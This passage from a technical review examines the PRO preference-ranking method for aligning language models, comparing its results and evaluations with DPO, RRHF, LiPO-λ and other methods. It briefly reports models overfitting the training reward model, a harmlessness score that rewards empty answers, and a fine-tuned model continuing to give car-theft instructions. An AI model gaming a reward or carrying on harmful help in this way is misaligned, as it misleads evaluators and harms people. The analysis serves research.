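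On the original pairs, the temperature has a side effect that the paper doesn't discuss. When the reward model disagrees with the labeler, the reward gap is negative, and the formula as written trains the model toward the response that the labeler rejected. The code may handle such cases separately. PRO without the temperature still beats DPO on these pairs by 2.3 points.

Removing both the SFT term and the temperature lowers the model's reward on the Alpaca lists to 32.33, below the 38.94 of LLaMA before any fine-tuning. A drop is unsurprising without the SFT term, but it is less clear why keeping the temperature alone is enough to prevent such a large drop. Song and colleagues attribute this to the temperature's lighter penalty on near-ties.

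The BLEU scores fit another explanation better. The published temperature favors likely text only in lists of three or more. Adding the temperature to the bare loss raises BLEU from 2.05 to 18.29 on the Alpaca lists and from 6.25 to 21.84 on the ChatGPT lists, but only from 5.14 to 9.85 on the original pairs. Better responses in the longer lists may explain part of the difference.

The collapsed models also show a problem with the grading. The model trained on the ChatGPT lists with neither part scores between 32 and 34 on the helpful subsets, about as low as untrained LLaMA scores on the hardest of them, and its BLEU on the harmlessness prompts is 5.93. Yet its harmlessness reward is 69.61, higher than DPO's 67.81 or BoN's 67.85. Evidently a model that can barely answer a question can still get a high harmlessness score, perhaps because an answer with little content does no harm. PRO's lead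 over DPO on the original pairs comes mostly from harmlessness, where PRO also has the lowest BLEU of the fine-tuned models, so that lead may not reflect better answers.

A model with a high average score can still fail in obvious ways. Song and colleagues show a conversation in which a user wants to steal a car and the assistant has already begun to help. The fine-tuned model goes on to give instructions. They attribute this to the misleading context and suggest supervising each turn of a conversation separately.

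### Lists of up to five responses

To see whether longer lists help, Song and colleagues extended the original pairs to three, four and five responses. In one series they added up to three responses from Alpaca, and in another up to three from ChatGPT. In an "ascending" series they added one from Curie (an older, weaker OpenAI model), then one from Alpaca, then one from ChatGPT. Another series used a random order. The paper's first version also had a descending series, which began with ChatGPT.

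Scores generally rose as the ranked lists got longer, but the gain depended heavily on which responses the team added. Alpaca responses after the first helped little, while each additional ChatGPT response kept improving the scores. In lists of four, adding one Curie and one Alpaca response produced a better model than adding two Alpaca responses, although Curie's responses are weaker. Song and colleagues attribute this to diversity, since varied bad examples teach the model more about what to avoid. In lists of five, adding one response from each of the three models worked nearly as well as adding three from ChatGPT.

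The diversity result is interesting, and it fits the worry that near-copies add little to a ranking. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of list length. In the ascending series, each response added to the list is better than the ones before it, and the weight on the SFT term grows sixteenfold between two responses and five. The chart also shows only PRO. BoN would improve with longer lists too, because the best of five responses is usually better than the best of three. Without results for BoN and DPO at the same lengths, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from PRO.

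### Adding the model's own samples

Song and colleagues also tried training with PRO on the model's own fresh responses, as RLHF does, and called this self-bootstrapping. They split the training data into parts. Before training on each part, they had the current model write a new response to every prompt in it and used the training reward model to place that response in the prompt's ranked list.

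Simply adding the model's own response to the ranking made the model overfit the reward model used in training. The team therefore barred that response from first place, so it could never become the example the model imitates.

| | PRO | With self-bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 55.35 | 54.20 |
| Plus Alpaca | 58.72 | 57.44 |
| Plus ChatGPT | 67.97 | 68.36 |

The reward fell on two datasets and rose slightly on the third. On the original pairs, BLEU rose from 21.54 to 23.77 even though the reward fell. Song and colleagues speculate that the method works only when the underlying model is strong, and they note that a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model may be too small to guide a model five times its size. They also concede that the gain on the ChatGPT lists may be smaller than the gain from adding another good ChatGPT response. The restriction on first place may be part of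 the problem, because it prevents the model from building on its own best answers, which is a large part of the benefit of reinforcement learning.

### Human and GPT-4 judgments

Since a reward model can be wrong about what people like, the team also asked three annotators and GPT-4 to compare answers from the version of PRO trained on the original pairs with the preferred responses in the dataset. GPT-4 judged each comparison twice, with the order swapped, to cancel any bias toward one position. The first version of the paper included the same kind of comparison with RRHF.

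| Comparison | Judge | PRO wins | Ties | PRO loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | People | 22.5% | 56.25% | 21.25% |
| Preferred response | GPT-4 | 55% | 4.37% | 40.63% |
| RRHF | People | 40% | 37.5% | 22.5% |
| RRHF | GPT-4 | 60.62% | 3.75% | 35.63% |

The paper doesn't give the number of prompts, but the percentages suggest 20 per subset, or 80 in all, with two GPT-4 judgments for each. Every human result for a single subset is a multiple of 5%, and every GPT-4 result is a multiple of 2.5%. If there were 80 prompts, people preferred PRO's answer 18 times, the dataset's answer 17 times, and neither 45 times.

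A difference of one answer doesn't show a preference. GPT-4's judgments would come to 88 wins and 65 losses, a margin of 14 percentage points. The 95% interval around that margin is about 15 points either way if all 160 judgments are independent. Two judgments of the same pair probably aren't, which would make the interval wider. So GPT-4's preference isn't clearly different from chance either. GPT-4 and people also disagreed on the helpful base subset, where GPT-4 favored PRO 77.5% of the time, while people favored each side 20% of the time and called the other 60% ties.

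PRO did better in the comparison with RRHF. People would have preferred PRO 32 times and RRHF 18 times. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time. GPT-4 favored PRO by 25 points, a margin more clearly above zero. The first version of the paper says that people and GPT-4 significantly favored PRO over RRHF. The AAAI version omits the RRHF results but keeps most of that sentence, which now ends with "significantly favoring PRO", although the only human result left is the near-even split between PRO and the dataset's responses. The paper has no error bars or significance tests for any of these judgments.

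According to the AAAI abstract, PRO achieves results comparable to "ChatGPT and human responses". The "human responses" are replies that a language model wrote and crowdworkers preferred. Matching them is a modest achievement, given how poorly a model trained to copy them scored. Neither the annotators nor GPT-4 compared PRO with ChatGPT, so the only evidence for that part of the claim is the reward model scores and BLEU. They also didn't compare PRO with DPO or BoN, or judge any model trained on the longer lists that PRO was designed for.

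## Tests and use by other researchers

### Whole rankings against all pairs

In 2024, Liu and colleagues at Google made the comparison missing from the PRO paper. They trained models with a listwise loss and with a logistic loss on every pair, using the same kind of score for both. They used T5, an older family of Google language models, and ran most of their tests on a version with 770 million parameters. After SFT, this model wrote eight responses to each prompt. A reward model with 11 billion parameters compared every pair of the eight, and each response's label was its average probability of winning. The team then trained the model on these lists with several ranking losses. The pairwise losses used all the pairs in a list, so they used as much data as the listwise losses did.

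The table shows the percentage of answers that beat the dataset's reference answer. The summaries are of Reddit posts, and the dialogue prompts come from the helpful part of HH-RLHF. The first judge is the reward model that labeled the training data, and the second is PaLM 2, a larger language model that was not used for the labeling.

| Loss | Summaries, reward model | Summaries, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
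|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise logistic (DPO) | 88.52 | 67.09 | 91.11 | 44.80 |
| ListMLE, labeled "DPO-PL (PRO)" | 88.27 | 67.13 | 90.61 | 43.25 |
| LiPO-λ, the team's own loss | 90.60 | 68.26 | 92.60 | 47.90 |

ListMLE did no better than the pairwise loss. Their 95% intervals overlap in every column, so the results are best read as a tie. When the team repeated the test with an 11-billion-parameter T5, models trained with the two losses scored within half a point of each other on every measure.

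Human raters also saw little difference between DPO and ListMLE. Given one summary from each model, they chose LiPO-λ's 40% of the time, DPO's 19% and ListMLE's 16%, and otherwise had no preference. On dialogue the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%. With the larger model, LiPO-λ's lead over DPO on summaries nearly disappeared. Raters chose LiPO-λ's summaries 27% of the time, DPO's 25% and ListMLE's 19%.

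A third dataset, OpenAssistant, has lists of three responses ranked by people. On this dataset, LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons with the reference answer, DPO 25.5% and ListMLE 23.5%. With only 155 test prompts, DPO's lead over ListMLE was three answers.

### Using the size of the gaps

Liu and colleagues attribute ListMLE's result to the fact that it uses only the order of the responses. Three responses with labels 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 produce the same loss as three with labels 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, although the second ranking is close to arbitrary. ListMLE also has to put tied responses in some order.

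LiPO-λ keeps DPO's logistic loss on each pair and multiplies it by a weight:

$$L=\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}\Delta_{ij}\,\log\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\right),\qquad \Delta_{ij}=\left|G_i-G_j\right|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{D_i}-\frac{1}{D_j}\right|$$

Here $\psi_i$ is the label of response $i$, $s_i$ is its DPO score, and $G_i=2^{\psi_i}-1$. The discount $D_i$ is $\log(1+\tau_i)$, where $\tau_i$ is the response's rank by the model's current scores. A pair therefore gets more weight when its labels are far apart and when swapping the two responses would change the top of the list.

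If three responses have labels of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 and the model already ranks them correctly, LiPO-λ's weights, with base-2 logarithms, are 0.05 for the first and second responses, 0.40 for the first and third, and 0.09 for the second and third. The near-tie gets about a ninth of the weight of the pair with the largest gap. PRO's dynamic temperature has the same purpose, but it multiplies each score separately, which can reverse the effect in lists of three or more. LiPO-λ multiplies the loss on the difference between two scores, so for a given pair of places in the ranking, a larger label gap always means more weight.

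This explains why LiPO-λ might beat ListMLE, but not why ListMLE only ties with DPO, which also doesn't use the labels' values. Liu and colleagues suggest that pairs are less prone to "ill-behaved listwise behaviors", but they didn't test what those behaviors are. Most of their losses, including the pairwise ones, performed better when lists had more than two responses. So the extra responses helped, but treating them as one Plackett-Luce ranking brought no measurable gain.

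It is less clear how far this counts against PRO, because the "DPO-PL (PRO)" loss is not the one Song and colleagues used. DPO-PL uses DPO's scores, which need a reference model and are not averaged over length, and it lacks PRO's SFT term and temperature. *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2024) also notes that listwise DPO and PRO have different reward functions. The criticism about label values applies only to PRO's plain loss, since the temperature uses reward gaps.

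The lists also differed from those in the PRO paper, which came from mixed sources. Here all eight responses came from the same model, and Plackett-Luce is least plausible when a list contains near-copies. ListMLE might do better on mixed lists. Even so, this is the best-controlled test of PRO's central idea, and it showed no advantage over training on all the pairs.

### A reproduction, and a tie with RRHF

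Hong, Tu and colleagues (2023) were the first outside team to run PRO itself, and they got nearly the published score. In *CycleAlign*, they trained LLaMA-7B with PRO and scored it with the same 6.9-billion-parameter reward model that Song and colleagues had used for grading. Their model scored 67.40, compared with the 67.97 that Song and colleagues reported when the ranked lists included ChatGPT responses. Starting from Alpaca instead of LLaMA gave 67.64. Two of the six CycleAlign authors worked at Alibaba, though none of the six had worked on PRO.

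The match is slightly less close than it looks. Untrained LLaMA, Alpaca and ChatGPT all scored 1.5 to 2 points higher in this evaluation than in the PRO paper, so the test here seems to have been slightly easier. PRO finished 3 points behind ChatGPT in this evaluation, compared with half a point in the PRO paper.

CycleAlign produces rankings during training. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and ChatGPT ranks them and adds a response of its own for the model to imitate. The model's own probabilities give a second ranking. Wherever the two rankings agree, the agreed order is added to ChatGPT's prompt as an example for later rounds. The model can then be trained with any ranking loss, and Hong and colleagues tried two.

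| Ranking loss, on LLaMA-7B | Alone | Within CycleAlign |
|---|---|---|
| RRHF | 63.12 | 68.43 |
| PRO | 67.40 | 68.41 |

PRO's lead over RRHF disappeared once both losses were used with fresh responses and ChatGPT's rankings. Some of that lead may not have been real, because Hong and colleagues copied RRHF's score of 63.12 from the PRO paper, which used a slightly harder test, instead of running RRHF themselves.

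The SFT term may also have hidden any difference between the ranking losses. CycleAlign weights it by $(n-1)^2$, which is 4 for three responses, while PRO's own weight would be 0.2. Because CycleAlign averages the SFT loss over tokens, the term pushes up the score of the imitated response with a gradient of 4. PRO's contrasts push up the best response's score with a gradient of at most 1, and RRHF's hinge loss with at most 2. With settings like these, training is mostly imitation, whichever ranking loss is used.

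Hong and colleagues also asked people and GPT-4 to compare plain PRO with the CycleAlign version, both trained from Alpaca. On harmlessness prompts, people preferred CycleAlign 69% of the time and PRO 22%, and the figures for GPT-4 were 70% and 29%. Yet the reward model gave PRO the higher harmlessness score, 73.13 against 71.32. This disagreement is a serious problem for the original evaluation, because most of PRO's lead over DPO on the original pairs came from harmlessness scores.

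### Two comparisons that PRO lost

The broadest comparison that includes PRO is in *LIRE* (2024), where Zhu, Liu and colleagues propose a competing method. They trained Alpaca-7B with seven methods on HH-RLHF and on a summarization dataset. Their own method, also called LIRE, turns the responses' log-probabilities into shares that add up to one, then maximizes the average reward weighted by those shares. Like LiPO-λ, it uses the size of the rewards as well as their order.

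The table gives the percentage of answers that beat a human-written or dataset answer, averaged over two reward models. In the columns with longer lists, the added responses came from Alpaca.

| Method | Dialogue, pairs | Dialogue, lists of six | Summaries, pairs | Summaries, lists of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.89 | – | 38.95 | – |
| PRO | 59.34 | 64.55 | 50.35 | 52.39 |
| RRHF | 65.25 | 69.69 | 46.70 | 66.46 |
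| DPO | 72.81 | 72.08 | 59.75 | 67.45 |
| LIRE | 76.50 | 77.98 | 70.15 | 73.12 |

When trained on pairs of responses, PRO came last of the seven methods on dialogue, behind plain SFT. On summaries it beat SFT, PPO and RRHF but was more than nine points behind DPO. Human judges also put PRO near the bottom on dialogue. They preferred the dataset's answer to PRO's 55% of the time, compared with 49% for SFT and 46% for DPO. Each percentage comes from 50 questions with about four judges, so the gap between PRO and SFT could be due to chance.

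The longer lists are the fairer test, since with two responses PRO has no ranking to use. On dialogue, going from two responses to six gained PRO 5.2 points, compared with 4.4 for RRHF and 1.5 for LIRE, while DPO lost 0.7. This somewhat supports the idea that PRO benefits from longer rankings. But on summaries, PRO gained only 2.0 points from a third response, less than any of the others. It also had the lowest win rate of the four methods on both tasks.

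These results deserve some caution. The LIRE team took the baselines' settings from their official code repositories and did not retune them for this data, though they say they ran no systematic search for their own method's settings either. One of the two reward models used for evaluation also supplied the rewards that LIRE maximizes. This favors LIRE but doesn't explain why PRO trails DPO and RRHF.

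PRO did much worse still in a test from August 2026. In *Language Chain in Alignment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to improve models in languages other than English. For each prompt, they built a list of four responses, ranked from best to worst: a good response in the prompt's language, the same response in English, a bad response in the prompt's language, and that bad response in English. Their method, CRPO, trains on this list with a LiPO-λ-type loss plus an SFT term. They also trained a model with PRO plus an SFT term on the same budget. GPT-5 compared each model's answers with those of a model trained with SFT only, so a 50% win rate means no improvement.

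| Model and language | PRO | SFT and DPO on pairs | CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Chinese | 24.97 | 60.37 | 62.36 |
| Llama-3-8B, Indonesian | 23.11 | 60.37 | 68.40 |
| Llama-3-8B, Swahili | 11.43 | 46.95 | 62.17 |
| Mistral-7B, Chinese | 13.42 | 56.14 | 63.10 |
| Mistral-7B, Indonesian | 13.29 | 58.50 | 68.19 |
| Mistral-7B, Swahili | 6.58 | 27.33 | 51.98 |

The PRO models usually answered in the right language, but their answers were far worse than the SFT model's. Lee and colleagues attribute this to CRPO's extra weight on mistakes near the top of the list, but that can't be the main reason. Ordinary DPO has no such weights and doesn't use the four-way ranking, yet it scored 60.37 in Chinese with Llama, only two points behind CRPO and 35 ahead of PRO.

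The missing reference model is a more likely cause. A model trained mostly on English may assign a much higher probability to an English response than to a Swahili one, and PRO then has to make large changes just to put the languages in the right order. DPO and CRPO avoid this because their scores all start out equal. Poor settings could also be a cause. Lee and colleagues report the weight of the SFT term for the other methods but not for PRO, and a model that falls this far below its SFT baseline usually needs different settings before anyone can judge the method.

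### What later listwise methods took from PRO

Researchers went on proposing listwise losses through 2025 and 2026, but they tended to build on DPO's score instead of PRO's. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, cite PRO as an example of a Plackett-Luce objective and then use the version with a reference model. Their concern is that the observed ranking may be wrong because of near-ties, disagreement between annotators or mistakes by the reward model. They therefore mix two losses:

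$$L = (1-\rho)\,L_{\mathrm{PL}}(\text{observed ranking}) + \rho\,L_{\mathrm{PL}}(\text{worst ranking})$$

Wu and colleagues prove that sorting the responses from the lowest current score to the highest gives the worst ranking, meaning the one with the highest loss. The second term penalizes the model for giving any one order too much probability. In their experiments, the correction mostly preserved performance with clean rankings and improved it with noisy ones. It would also work with PRO's scores, since the proof depends only on the form of the Plackett-Luce loss.

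Tang and Feng (2025) replaced the ranking model. In *Beyond Pairwise*, they fit language models to ranked data by maximum likelihood under two choice models. The first is the multinomial logit, which Plackett-Luce applies at each step. The second is from the Mallows family, in which a ranking becomes less probable the further it is from a central ranking. Their framework includes DPO and SimPO as special cases. SimPO is a pairwise method that has no reference model and, like PRO, averages log-probabilities over length.

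Such papers often describe PRO as background without using it as a baseline. *RaCT* (2024), which trains language models to rank items by reasoning step by step, summarizes PRO among earlier methods and introduces its own loss. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) compares a new listwise loss only with DPO and SimPO in its main results. Proximalized Preference Optimization (2025) is a different method with the same acronym.

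*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a new reason to want full rankings. People disagree, and a single ranking model averages over groups with different tastes. Suppose half the annotators rank four responses A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. If each annotator ranks only three of the four, the data look the same as if the two groups held the orders A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. In general, rankings of $2k-1$ or fewer responses aren't enough to recover $k$ groups, so pairs are too short even for two groups.

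Li and colleagues fit one Plackett-Luce model to each group, again with DPO's scores. On data with four ranking criteria, their method correctly predicted which of two responses ranked higher 75.0% of the time. Splitting the rankings into pairs lowered this to 71.6%. That favors whole rankings, but the standard deviations over three runs are almost 3 points, and the test doesn't measure how well a model writes responses.

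The available data may have limited PRO's use as much as its results did. Cho (2026) observes in *Preference Packing* that almost all open preference datasets consist of pairs. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) point out in *GroupDPO* that dataset builders often sample several responses to a prompt and score them all, then keep only one good response and one bad one for DPO.

Researchers have also turned to tasks that don't require ranked responses. In mathematics and programming, a program can check whether an answer is correct, and reinforcement learning can use the result as its reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), now has about 35 pages on methods of this kind and about 12 on the offline methods related to DPO.

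### More responses, and what they cost

Leng and colleagues tested whether training on several responses per prompt works better than training on one pair. For each prompt, they took the eight responses that a reward model scored highest and the eight it scored lowest, and treated each set as unordered. They compared DPO on a random pair with four losses that use all of these responses. They cited PRO but did not run it, and its loss would not fit unordered sets.

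With a 7-billion-parameter model, DPO averaged 48.5 across the benchmarks, while the group losses averaged between 50.9 and 52.0. With a 32-billion-parameter model, DPO averaged 56.5 and the group losses averaged between 57.5 and 59.6. The group losses gave no overall gain with the smallest model, which had 4 billion parameters. Their advantage also shrank when DPO trained on the best and worst responses instead of a random pair. For the 7-billion-parameter model, scores rose as groups grew from two responses to eight and leveled off by sixteen.

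The four group losses performed similarly. The one that averages DPO's loss over every pair of a good and a bad response had the highest average score on both larger models. As in the Google tests, using more responses mattered more than the form of the loss. Leng and colleagues also found that an SFT term on the good responses prevented several methods from collapsing.

Longer lists need more memory. The gradient for one response depends on the scores of all the others, so a simple implementation keeps the intermediate results for the whole list until it has computed the loss. Leng and colleagues avoid this by running the model twice. They store only the scores from the first run and use them to calculate how strongly the loss should push each response's score up or down. In the second run, they treat those numbers as constants and process the responses one at a time. The gradient is the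 same and peak memory hardly grows with the size of the group, but the method needs one extra forward pass. This should work for PRO too, because its ranking loss depends on the responses only through their scores.

Standard training code also wastes computation by processing the prompt again for every response. Cho puts the prompt in the sequence once, places all the responses after it, and blocks each response from attending to the others. On three datasets of pairs, this cut peak memory by 20% to 37% and training time by 20% to 22% at the same batch size. Cho did not test lists of more than two responses, but his formula for the amount of attention computation covers them. It gives a fifth less computation for a 600-token prompt with five 200-token responses, but 2.7 times as much for a 200-token prompt with five 400-token responses. The method therefore suits long prompts with short responses.

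Li and colleagues found that training a mixture of 12 Plackett-Luce models on a small language model, with 600 million parameters, took more than 48 gigabytes of memory once lists had over 20 responses. They reduced memory use by up to a factor of three by computing a few responses exactly and estimating the scores of the others from them. A single ranking model like PRO needs far less memory, because its use grows only with the length of the list, while a mixture's also grows with the number of groups. Memory use is manageable at the three to five responses that Song and colleagues used.
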